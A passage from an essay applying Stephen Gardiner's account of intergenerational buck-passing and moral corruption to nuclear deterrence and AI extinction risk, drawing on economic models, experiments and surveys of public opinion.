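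Far fewer pools survived when the vote bound only three players and left two free to take what they liked. In simulations based on the players' actual choices, 1.5 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial voting, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound everyone. Hauser and colleagues liken partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol.

Later studies support the main findings. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) describes a similar game with 415 players and a limit of 40 units. Some players knew the limit, and others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. Voting sustained the pool in both cases, while groups without a vote often emptied it. The uncertainty had little effect, although it had reduced cooperation in many earlier experiments of other kinds. Hauser worked on both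 studies, so this is not a fully independent replication. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) describes a laboratory game in which players contributed to a good that only later groups would enjoy. Groups seldom raised enough on their own, and letting members punish one another only partly solved the problem.

In *Intra- and Intergenerational Discounting in the Climate Game*, Jacquet and colleagues (2013) let players contribute to a shared climate target or keep their money and risk losing a further sum. The reward for selfishness was always immediate, while the reward for cooperation came a day later, several weeks later, or decades later and to a much larger number of people. Every group whose reward was decades away missed the target, and a delay of weeks reduced cooperation less. Because the most delayed rewards also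 went to other people, the result does not show how much of the failure came from impatience and how much from indifference to strangers.

People seem to cooperate more when they have a personal stake in the outcome. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the resource themselves, much as people who expect a long life will inherit some of the results of their choices. These players cooperated more, except when they heard recordings of people chatting. The researchers suspect that the sound made the group seem larger and a future benefit less likely.

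The percentages in these games are weak evidence of how real generations would behave. Balmford and colleagues paid a bonus of at most one dollar, so generosity cost players little, and the "future generations" were strangers who were already alive. Real voters also face lobbying and disputes about the facts, but they care about their own descendants, which could make them more generous than the players. The games do show that a caring majority can fail to protect its successors when nothing restrains the minority, which fits Gardiner's emphasis on institutions.

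Elections may not provide that restraint. Balmford and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which cooperation fell when players elected representatives to decide for them. A national vote also doesn't bind other countries, so for a global danger it resembles the partial vote that failed.

In Gardiner's model each generation makes things worse for the next, but in Hauser's game the first group to take too much ruins the pool for everyone who follows. An existential catastrophe would resemble the game in this respect, and extinction would leave no later generations.

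## How the threat of extinction changes the intergenerational problem

In Gardiner's model, a front-loaded good is certain to harm later groups, whereas nuclear arsenals and advanced AI may never cause a catastrophe. If they do, the people who took the risk could be among the dead, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to inherit the damage.

### Small gambles, repeated

If each generation runs an independent risk *r* of catastrophe, humanity's chance of getting through *n* generations is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The table gives that chance for two values of *r*.

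| Risk per generation | After 1 | After 3 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| One in six | 83% | 58% | 16% | 3% |

One in six is close to the 17 per cent chance of catastrophe per century that Shulman and Thornley's figures imply. If each generation ran that risk, humanity would probably not survive four generations. A 1 per cent risk looks negligible to the generation that runs it, but over ten generations it adds up to almost 10 per cent.

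The generational model can include such gambles. Suppose again that each group starts with a well-being of 100 and can raise it to 102. Doing so now carries a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that reduces its own well-being, and that of every later group, to zero. The gamble raises G1's expected well-being to 0.99 × 102, or about 101. G2 has to survive G1's gamble as well as its own, so it can expect 0.99² × 102, or just under 100. G10 can expect 92, and G50 only 62. Buck-passing therefore remains possible even when each group shares the danger it creates.

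If the risk were one in six, G1's expected well-being would be only 85, and it would refuse the gamble for its own sake. The break-even risk is about 2 per cent (1 − 100/102). It rises with the benefit, so a group that could raise its well-being to 150 would accept any risk up to 33 per cent.

The zero for later groups can stand for people who live in the ruins of a permanent collapse, or for people who never exist because of extinction. Philosophers disagree about whether never existing wrongs anyone, but extinction would certainly have victims among the living, including children who had no say in the gamble.

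### Whether self-interest is enough

If the danger is near, people have a selfish reason to prevent it, so failing to prevent it looks like a mistake or a coordination problem. DeCanio and Fremstad took roughly this view of climate change. According to Gardiner, they described it as an existential threat too probable to ignore, and assumed it could engage each country's concern for its own survival.

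Self-interest justifies spending a great deal to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that value, removing the 1 per cent risk of death over ten years that Shulman and Thornley estimated for an American is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Reducing the risk by only a tenth would be worth $10,000.

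Jones models how much of national income people should spend on reducing AI risk if they care only about themselves. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in reduced economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

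These results depend on guesses about how well the spending would work. When Jones varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations but zero in a third, mainly because the risk in those was very low or very hard to reduce.

The objection is therefore partly right, because buck-passing alone cannot explain why a government would ignore a substantial near-term risk of extinction. But if future people count, self-interested people would still spend too little on reducing that risk. In Jones's baseline case, selfish spending removes about 67 per cent of the removable risk. If people also valued the lives of one future generation as large as the present population, they would spend 29.5 per cent of GDP and remove 87 per cent of it.

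Self-interest also fails when the risk in any one lifetime is very small, as may be true of nuclear deterrence, or when the living expect a large reward for taking the risk, as may be true of advanced AI.

### The intergenerational arms race

In the 2011 book, Gardiner gave another reply to the hope that a looming catastrophe will finally make people act (that they will be "saved by disaster"). He argued that the prospect of increasingly severe climate change may make matters worse by setting off the equivalent of an intergenerational arms race.

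His self-defence case shows how this could happen. A frightened generation can reduce the danger for everyone or protect itself. Suppose that past emissions have already made severe heat and crop failures unavoidable over the next thirty years. Cutting emissions further would mostly help people later on, while air conditioning, irrigation and sea walls would help people now. If the frightened generation burns coal to build and power these defences, it makes the next generation's disaster worse and gives that generation even more reason to do the same.

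Fear may still help when the easiest way for people to protect themselves also protects their successors. For example, deflecting an asteroid that would hit next year also saves everyone who might live afterwards. Gardiner's argument applies when people protect themselves by moving the danger into the future.

### Who gains and who pays under nuclear deterrence

In his 2007 article, Rendall criticized nuclear deterrence by starting from the views of "nuclear optimists" such as the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who think that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious because nobody would risk losing whole cities for a small gain. He set aside the arguments most critics make, that nuclear war is likelier than supporters of deterrence think or that it is wrong to threaten civilians. Rendall argued that relying on nuclear weapons is foolish if the optimists are wrong and exploitative if they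 are right.

Only the present inhabitants of nuclear-armed states gain from the protection of nuclear weapons. Neutral countries would suffer the side effects of a nuclear war without having been protected, wild animals would suffer more than in a conventional war, and the damage to later generations could last for thousands of years.

The argument depends on war coming eventually. Waltz wrote that the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero", and Rendall replied that this is not good enough. Rendall thought 1 per cent a year was a plausible guess for the risk during the Cold War, and noted that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war passes 50 per cent after 69 years. Even at 0.1 per cent a year, it passes 50 per cent within 700 years.

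The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not show whether deterrence is very safe or quite dangerous. Even if the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, there would be a 45 per cent chance of getting through eighty years without one (0.99⁸⁰).

The political scientist Joseph Nye answered that the risk need not stay constant. He relied on a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin, in which a risk that starts at 1 per cent a year and falls by a fifth every year adds up to less than 5 per cent over all time. The arithmetic is right, but Rendall thought such steady progress was optimistic even for people who believe international politics can improve. Realists, who expect states to keep competing for power, have no reason to expect it. Rendall's claim that catastrophe is almost certain is therefore strongest against realists. Someone who expects lasting peace or effective missile defences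 within a century or two can reject it.

The harm from nuclear deterrence is easy to miss because nuclear wars are rare. Suppose that each generation without nuclear weapons has a 30 per cent chance of a war that kills 5 per cent of its people, and each generation with them has a 2 per cent chance of a war that kills half. Nuclear weapons then reduce each person's chance of dying in a war from 1.5 to 1 per cent, so deterrence is in the interest of the living. On average, forty-nine generations out of fifty would see no nuclear war and could reasonably call the policy a success. But the chance of at least one nuclear war within fifty generations is 64 per cent.

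In his 2021 chapter, Rendall called deterrence a front-loaded good for this reason. Continuing it may be a good selfish gamble for every generation until war breaks out, so the policy always has defenders. Franziska Stärk (2025), in *False Twins*, argues that the injustice is harder to recognise than in the climate case, partly because a nuclear war has no predictable date. Rising temperatures give people some warning of what they are passing on.

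Rendall argued that people who did not know whether they would be born in 1960, 2400 or 3700 would not agree to deterrence, because if it fails, the descendants of the wartime generation inherit the ruins. The wartime generation at least enjoyed the protection until then. If only that generation suffered, Rendall thought, it would be reasonable to defend deterrence by saying that every generation makes the same bargain and that the one alive when war comes is simply unlucky.

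Nye objected that survival is not the only thing worth handing down, and that deterrence may also protect liberty. Rendall asked whether the Crusaders would have been entitled to risk a nuclear holocaust to keep Jerusalem Christian. He argued that political ideals seldom last more than a few centuries, while a habitable planet can support life for millions of years. He allowed a possible exception for a country whose enemies intend genocide, because nuclear weapons might then protect its future generations too. The Crusader analogy is less persuasive if the alternative to deterrence is a tyranny that could last indefinitely.

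Rendall did not recommend immediate disarmament by the United States and Russia, because in a crisis they might rush to rebuild their weapons, and the side that thought it was ahead might attack first. He preferred arsenals of around 200 warheads each, even if this made war somewhat more likely. He thought a smaller war sooner would be better than an unlimited one later, because the people who chose the policy would bear more of the harm.

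He took seriously the worry that deep arms cuts could interrupt trends, such as the spread of democracy, that might eventually make war obsolete. But he answered that states with huge arsenals should then be working much harder to encourage those trends. In the 2000 fiscal year, the United States spent only $16 million on direct assistance to democracy in Russia.

Rendall's case stays close to Gardiner's model because he expected a nuclear war to leave survivors. He noted that if such a war killed everyone, the average well-being of all people who had ever lived might remain fairly high. A theory that aims only to maximise the average might therefore not condemn the policy, but he thought this hardly counted in the policy's favour.

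### When the living would gain from the gamble

Deterrence gives people a somewhat better chance of living out a normal life, while superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might let them live much longer. Suppose someone has 40 years left to live, and launching a superintelligent system would either kill everyone at once or give that person 1,000 years to live. If the risk of extinction is 50 per cent, launching gives that person an expected 500 years. Measured by that person's expected years of life, launching is better than doing nothing as long as the risk is below 1 − 40/1,000, or 96 per cent.

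Greater wealth alone would not justify such a gamble under most of the assumptions in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). In the paper's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. An average American values a year of life at about six years' consumption, so the annual risk is equivalent to losing 0.01 × 6, or 6 per cent, of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. Extra consumption matters less to people as they become richer, so they value a year of life at more years' consumption. They should stop pursuing AI-driven growth when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

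How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, people should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, they should not start at all, because the first year would bring a loss of 12 per cent and a gain of only 10. Jones says he made up the annual risks to illustrate the trade-off.

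The result changes if AI also lengthens lives. In a second model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction when people first use it. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting when γ is 2, both with and without longer lives. In the longer-lives case, AI cuts the normal death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Effect on consumption | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
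|---|---|---|
| Grows by 10% a year | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Becomes infinite at once | 7.1% | 30.4% |

Even infinite wealth adds little, because this model limits how much well-being consumption can provide. Extra years of life have no such limit, and people can weigh them directly against the years that extinction would take away. Jones adds that his model treats the death of a tenth of the population the same as a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. An individual's risk of death is the same in both cases, but only extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

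Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument from longer lives much further. He counts only the interests of people who already exist and assumes they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence at once would increase average life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 97 per cent. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

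The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. If people discounted future years of life by 3 per cent a year, it would be about 44 per cent even with the full 1,400 years.

Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the system safer. Let *m*₀ be the present death rate (1/40 a year), *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. His equations imply that the living do best to launch when the remaining risk has fallen to

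(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, which takes about nine years from a starting risk of 50 per cent. If research halves the risk each year, the best wait from the same starting point is about four years, and the remaining risk is 3 per cent.

The interests of present and future people diverge here. With the slower research, waiting another year would reduce the risk from about 19 to 17 per cent. People now alive would not gain from the delay, because about one in forty of them would die during the year and miss the benefits. People not yet born cannot die while they wait, and the delay would improve their chance of ever living. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk and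 future people counted.

His equations also give a numerical version of Gardiner's arms race. Suppose that war or new weapons doubled the ordinary death rate to one in twenty a year. The living would then do best to launch after about four years instead of nine, and to accept an extinction risk of 32 per cent instead of 19. A generation that inherited a more dangerous world would therefore take a larger risk with everyone else's future. Bostrom likewise finds that a rising death rate shortens the best pause.

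On purely selfish grounds, old and sick people should favour an earlier launch than young and healthy people, because they have less time to wait. Bostrom allows that many older people care about their grandchildren, but adds that the young also care about their parents. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he belongs to an age group that should, by this reasoning, be more impatient than most.

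In an introductory note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left out the question of how to minimise existential risk, and that an overall judgement about what humanity should do would have to consider this and other factors. Based on his models, he advises moving quickly towards very capable AI and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully. During the pause, researchers could test the actual system.

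Selfish reasoning could also weaken the effect of safety research. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that deploying AGI at a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. He warned that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. A technique that made a system safe enough for such an actor, but not for humanity, could lead the actor to launch it sooner.

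Jones found that giving more weight to future people can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not affect death rates, valuing the future more highly lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too.

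However, Jones compares AI now with no AI ever, and he acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. If a safer launch is possible later, future people can have the longer lives without the larger risk, and most of the benefit of launching early goes to people who would otherwise die before the later launch.

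## How unsettled moral theory makes inaction easy to defend

How much risk a generation may take with the future depends on how much future people count, which philosophers disagree about. Such disagreements make up the theoretical storm. Gardiner's 2011 book includes among these problems international justice and the fact that present choices shape both who later people will be and what they will want. Gardiner thinks these problems are most harmful in combination, because together with the other storms they encourage moral corruption.

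A government that does not want to pay for protection can pick an open question in ethics or economics and adopt the answer that costs it least, without denying that future people matter. Because people can sincerely hold any of the answers, a self-serving choice is hard to spot.

### Discounting

A discount rate converts future costs and benefits into present values. At a yearly rate *r*, a harm of size *H* in *t* years has a present value of *H* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ. Suppose a harm of 1,000 will occur in 200 years.

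| Discount rate | Calculation | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 / 1.01²⁰⁰ | about 137 |
| 5% | 1,000 / 1.05²⁰⁰ | about 0.06 |

At a discount rate of 1 per cent, it is worth spending up to 137 today to prevent the harm, but at 5 per cent it is not worth spending even 1. The gap widens with time. Discounting lives at 5 per cent makes the deaths of eight billion people in 500 years count for less than one death today, while at 1 per cent they count for about 55 million.

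Economists have several reasons to discount, and most of them apply poorly to extinction. The first is that money earns a return. Someone who invested 0.06 at 5 per cent would have about 1,000 after 200 years and could use it to compensate the victims. But someone has to set the money aside, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate. The second is that later people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. This supports discounting dollars but not lives, and it fails if a catastrophe makes later people poorer. The third is that something else may end humanity before the harm occurs. If the chance of that is 0.1 per cent a year, a harm of 1,000 in 200 years should count for about 819.

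None of these reasons implies that a person's well-being matters less because it comes later. Yet an official who applies a 5 per cent rate from the bond market to nuclear waste gets the same result as someone who believes that later well-being matters less, without having to defend that belief. In 2006, Gardiner listed simple calculations with high discount rates among the considerations politicians stress to make inaction look excusable. He later complained that policy debate neglects versions of utilitarianism that are popular among philosophers. He thinks supporters of these versions should not let cost-benefit analysts who rely on market rates and prices speak for everyone who cares about welfare.

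### Victims who would not otherwise have existed

Derek Parfit described the non-identity problem in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A major policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two it will have changed who exists. In the numerical version of Gardiner's model, G5 has a well-being of 62 because four earlier groups passed the buck. If they had not, G5's well-being would have been 100, but G5 would have consisted of different people. No actual member of G5 can complain that she would otherwise have been better off, and if her life is worth living, she may be glad that her predecessors acted as they did. Di Paola notes that the problem undermines the idea that present people can wrong future generations.

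Parfit did not conclude that such choices are harmless. A utilitarian can say that 62 is worse than 100, no matter who has it. Other philosophers argue that a polluter violates the rights even of people who owe their existence to the pollution. Neither answer is generally accepted, so someone who wants to do nothing can truthfully say that philosophers still disagree about who the victim is.

Extinction raises a related problem, because the future people it affects never exist. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that an AI catastrophe would not wrong the people it prevents from existing. They are answering the philosopher William MacAskill, who compares work for the far future to abolitionist and feminist campaigns that succeeded only after the campaigners had died. In their view, those reformers confronted injustices of their own time and helped the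 next generation.

On this view, extinction would still be a disaster because it would kill everyone alive, but it would not be much worse than a catastrophe with survivors. In a world of eight billion people, a disaster that kills 80 per cent takes 6.4 billion lives, and one that kills everyone takes 1.6 billion more. Someone who accepts both arguments can claim that a reckless generation does not wrong its successors, because people born into a ruined world owe that generation their existence, and extinction leaves no successors to wrong.

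### What the public thinks

Parfit thought that the step from a nuclear war that killed nearly everyone to extinction was worse than the step from peace to that war, because only extinction would also destroy humanity's entire future. He expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this prediction on 1,251 people in Britain. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. People who chose the last two found extinction "uniquely bad".

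In the plain version, only 50 of 213 did so. Other participants saw altered versions, and the team repeated the study with 855 Americans.

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
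| Humanity has a very long and happy future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the plain version were statistically significant except the American result for sterility. Among Oxford students, the share rose from 37 per cent in the plain version to 77 per cent in the version with the happy future. Among people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause, it was already 86 per cent in the plain version, though only 28 of their answers counted.

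Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people think about the immediate victims and overlook the long term. That is plausible, but participants who read the plain version were not told whether the survivors would recover. Someone who thought civilisation would never recover from losing 80 per cent of its people could consider the long term and still see little further loss in extinction. Participants who got the reminder read that recovery was possible, and those who got the happy-future version read that it would happen, so both changes affected more than people's attention. The same team also ran the replications. Because the results depend so much on the wording, campaigners for caution and defenders of inaction can each find one to quote.

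### Small and disputed probabilities

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, and experts dispute both for human extinction. Suppose a safety measure costs 100 and would halve the risk of a harm of 100,000. The measure is worth 5,000 if the risk is 10 per cent, but only 5 if the risk is 0.01 per cent. A government that doesn't want to pay can defend inaction by choosing the lower estimate, and there are no past human extinctions to test that estimate against.

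Jecker and colleagues ask what the odds of an AI catastrophe are, since forecasters lack the actuarial statistics they have for asteroid strikes. They suggest methods from ordinary hazard analysis, in which risk is hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Halving each factor would cut the risk to an eighth of its starting level, even if nobody knew that level. But how much a society should pay for the reduction depends on the starting level.

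Very large stakes cause a different problem. Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. On that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive. Many people reasonably doubt that such a small probability should settle policy, and some theorists prefer rules that are more averse to risk or more precautionary. But this doubt doesn't apply to extinction risk estimates of several per cent, such as those of Ord and many AI researchers. Someone who dismisses those estimates as speculation about tiny probabilities is using a real problem in moral theory to avoid an ordinary risk calculation.

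The public does not think the risk is tiny. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent. But the median American thought the chance would have to reach 30 per cent before prevention became society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant thought 40 per cent. Americans ranked extinction sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

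The researchers then tried to change these priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered how likely a disaster that killed everyone in a city of a million would have to be before it deserved top priority. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but did not significantly change how they divided resources between extinction and other problems. In another experiment, a short course in multiplying probabilities by outcomes did not change priorities either.

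Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. If so, people may choose a probability threshold to fit a priority they already have, much as Gardiner would expect. But they may also simply care more about suffering happening now, a preference the researchers did not examine closely.

### Recognising a wrong without a full theory

Di Paola accuses Gardiner of inconsistency in comparing the present generation to John Dashwood in Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. Dashwood promises his dying father that he will look after the women of the family, then lets his wife talk him out of it. Di Paola points out that individuals today have made no such promise to distant people. In Gardiner's comparison, norms of global and intergenerational justice take the place of the promise, but his theoretical storm seems to cast doubt on those norms.

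If duties to future people are clear, moral theory is in better shape than Gardiner admits. If they are unclear, Di Paola argues, people have no better judgement to appeal to when they try to clean up the debate. He adds that better theories might even show that people were wrong to feel obligated to future generations.

Gardiner answers that people can still make some moral judgments even though they lack robust theories. He quotes John Rawls's remark that an answer may often be clearly mistaken even when no alternative doctrine is available. People can start from clear failures, work out constraints that would rule out those failures, and look for conclusions that rival theories share.

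This reply works against the more extreme attempts to excuse inaction by citing gaps in theory. Someone can reject a discount rate that values eight billion future lives at less than one life today without knowing the right rate, and can condemn a company for burying poison that will reach a city's water in 300 years without solving the non-identity problem. But such clear cases do not show whether a country should spend 1 or 10 per cent of its income on safety. They are also harder to find when the living might gain centuries of life from a gamble, as in Bostrom's model.

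Gardiner also argues that governments did make a promise. In the 1992 climate convention, they committed themselves to protecting present and future generations, and in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord they interpreted this as limiting warming to 2°C. Di Paola could reply that he was writing about individuals. But Gardiner thinks the promise makes only a small difference, because most of the moral reason to act would remain without it. This reasoning also applies to dangers that no treaty mentions.

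### Fairness and beneficence

Pellegrino holds that present people owe future people only beneficence, which is a looser duty than fairness. People owe fairness to particular others, who can complain if they don't receive it. Beneficence is a duty to do good, and it usually leaves more freedom over whom to help and how much. In Gardiner's summary, Pellegrino also thinks that present people have strong duties of justice to those already suffering from climate change, so the living would have the stronger claim when money is short.

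Gardiner replies that the core example is wrong on grounds of welfare alone. He also argues that severe buck-passing seems so unfair that anyone who relies only on beneficence must show that their view would not permit outcomes that seem manifestly unjust. He thinks indirect utilitarians, who judge rules and commitments by their long-run effects, can do this by arguing that a firm commitment against severe buck-passing would do more good than deciding case by case.

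Gardiner warns that helping today's poor does not justify ignoring future people, and can be a tempting cover for moral corruption. Every generation will have its own poor, so if their claims always come first, each generation has a respectable reason to leave protecting the future to the next one. Affluent people could often help both the poor and future people by giving up luxuries, and a government that presents the choice as one between the two groups leaves that option out.

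### Whether longtermism closes the gap

Longtermism, as MacAskill defines it, is the view that improving the distant future is one of the main moral priorities of the present. Longtermists typically count a future person's well-being as fully as a living person's, and many think the loss of future lives is bad even if it wrongs nobody. This gives them answers to two of the problems above, discounting and non-identity. Their arguments still depend on disputed probabilities, and the size of the future makes any error in those probabilities matter more.

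Jecker and colleagues think the focus on extinction diverts attention from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased medical advice, misinformation and loss of privacy. They note that many of the warnings come from technology leaders, who have a conflict of interest in leading the ethical debate because their companies profit from AI. They also fear that people could use predictions of extinction to justify sacrificing the rights of people alive today.

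Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people remained aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems. This counts against the claim that such discussion diverts public attention, but it does not settle whether it diverts money and political effort. Jecker and colleagues report that MacAskill accepts that longtermism would direct some resources away from problems such as global poverty.

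They also argue that halting AI because of existential risk is inconsistent with doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. A government could resolve the inconsistency by doing more about all of them, but it could also cite its neglect of one danger to excuse neglecting another.

A vast future is mostly a reason for caution, even though every year of delay postpones its benefits. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of that future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save ten million years on average.

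A longtermist who favours haste therefore has to argue that delay is itself dangerous. Jecker and colleagues, who are not longtermists, mention benefits that could support such an argument, including faster progress in green technology and two new antibiotics that researchers found with AI. Suppose other existential risks total 0.2 per cent a year and advanced AI would remove them. Waiting ten years would then add about 2 percentage points of risk, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. Nobody can measure either quantity that precisely, so a developer who wants to move quickly can choose estimates that favour haste while claiming to act for future generations.

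## How self-serving reasoning distorts the debate

A developer who picks the estimates that favour haste may sincerely believe them, because people often come to believe arguments that suit them. Gardiner's account of moral corruption explains how this tendency can distort a whole debate. In *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, Gardiner (2010) described moral corruption as "the subversion of our moral discourse to our own ends".

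### How a weak argument wins

Self-serving reasoning starts when people can enjoy a benefit only by leaving the burden to someone else. They want the benefit, but they also want to think well of themselves and avoid criticism. When they hear an argument that seems to permit what they want to do, they check it less carefully than they would check an argument for making a sacrifice, because they would like it to be true.

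Checking some arguments more carefully than others can do a lot of damage even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose a government hears ten bad arguments for a costly safety measure and ten bad arguments against it. It spots the flaws in nine of the arguments for the measure, but in only five of those against it. That leaves one bad argument for acting and five for doing nothing, even though the government examined all twenty.

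Gardiner's 2011 book takes a fuller definition of moral corruption from Immanuel Kant, which Di Paola quotes. People who rationalise cast doubt on whether a moral demand is valid or as strict as it seems. They then reshape the demand to fit their wishes, until it no longer has the features that made them respect it. A corrupted person may therefore still profess the original duty after replacing it with a less demanding one.

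### The Dashwoods

Gardiner's comparison with John Dashwood draws on the second chapter of *Sense and Sensibility*. John at first means to keep his promise to his dying father by giving each of his three half-sisters £1,000. The £3,000 total is less than one year of the extra income he has just inherited. His wife Fanny objects, and he reduces the gift in the course of a single conversation.

| What John means to give | Why he reduces it |
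|---|---|
| £1,000 to each sister | It would impoverish their little boy, and half-sisters are hardly relations |
| £500 to each sister | The sisters will have enough money of their own when their mother dies |
| £100 a year to their mother | She might live more than fifteen years, and the total would then exceed £1,500 |
| £50 now and then | His father surely never meant him to give money at all |
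| Help with moving house, and presents of fish and game | |

By the end, John thinks that doing more would be unnecessary and perhaps improper. He has changed his mind about what he promised, so he does not think he has broken his promise.

Some of Fanny's arguments contain a little truth. Parents do have special duties to their children, and an annuity can cost more than a single payment. But John never asks whether a boy who will inherit a large estate would be poor without the £3,000. He also makes several of the reductions himself, and Fanny only supplies the reason.

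Gardiner points out that even Fanny sees she needs strong arguments to overcome the promise. She can't simply tell John to keep the money because it is his, so she appeals to his duty to his son. A government can likewise cite its duty to present citizens when it leaves a danger to later ones.

The philosopher Henry Shue also uses the Dashwoods in *Climate dreaming* (2017), and concludes that moral corruption seems to be "intellectual sloth, serving self-interest". He criticizes the hope that later generations will remove carbon dioxide from the air, which lets people put off cutting emissions now. He thinks resisting such hopes takes only a sense of justice, a little study and some hard thinking. Sloth describes John well enough, but Fanny works hard at her arguments. Clever people may be more vulnerable to moral corruption than Shue suggests, because they can find better reasons for what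 they already want.

### Eight strategies

In 2006 Gardiner listed eight strategies that can lead to moral corruption: distraction, complacency, unreasonable doubt, selective attention, delusion, pandering, false witness and hypocrisy. He was writing about climate politics and discussed only selective attention in any detail, but people in debates about nuclear weapons and AI have made similar charges or invited them.

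Jecker and colleagues argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. Rendall in effect accused Waltz of complacency for being satisfied with a probability of nuclear war that "approaches zero".

Doubt becomes unreasonable when someone demands more proof than the decision requires. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, complained in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that people who fear an AI catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. It is fair to ask for one, but in the same essay he confidently predicted a tireless AI tutor for every child and much faster economic growth, without holding those forecasts to the same standard.

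Selective attention means dwelling on the considerations that make inaction look excusable. Gardiner suspects scholars of it as well as politicians. Scholars who model climate change as a prisoner's dilemma between countries don't have to ask what people alive today are doing to future generations, and he thinks this may be one reason the model is so popular. Describing AI development as a race can also be selective, if the description leaves out the racers' own choices.

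Nuclear history has examples of the other four. T. K. Jones, a US Defense Department official, told the reporter Robert Scheer in the early 1980s that Americans could survive a nuclear war by digging holes and covering them with doors and earth, if there were enough shovels to go around. If Jones believed this, it was a delusion. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy told anxious voters that the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles, when it was ahead. That looks like pandering, although it is unclear how much Kennedy knew at the time.

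General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project to build the atomic bomb, appears to have given false witness in November 1945. He told a Senate committee that, as he understood it from doctors, death from radiation was "very pleasant", although reports from Hiroshima had already described victims dying in agony. Countries without nuclear weapons accuse the five recognised nuclear powers of hypocrisy. Those powers agreed under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to pursue disarmament in good faith, but they still have their arsenals and condemn other states for trying to acquire one.

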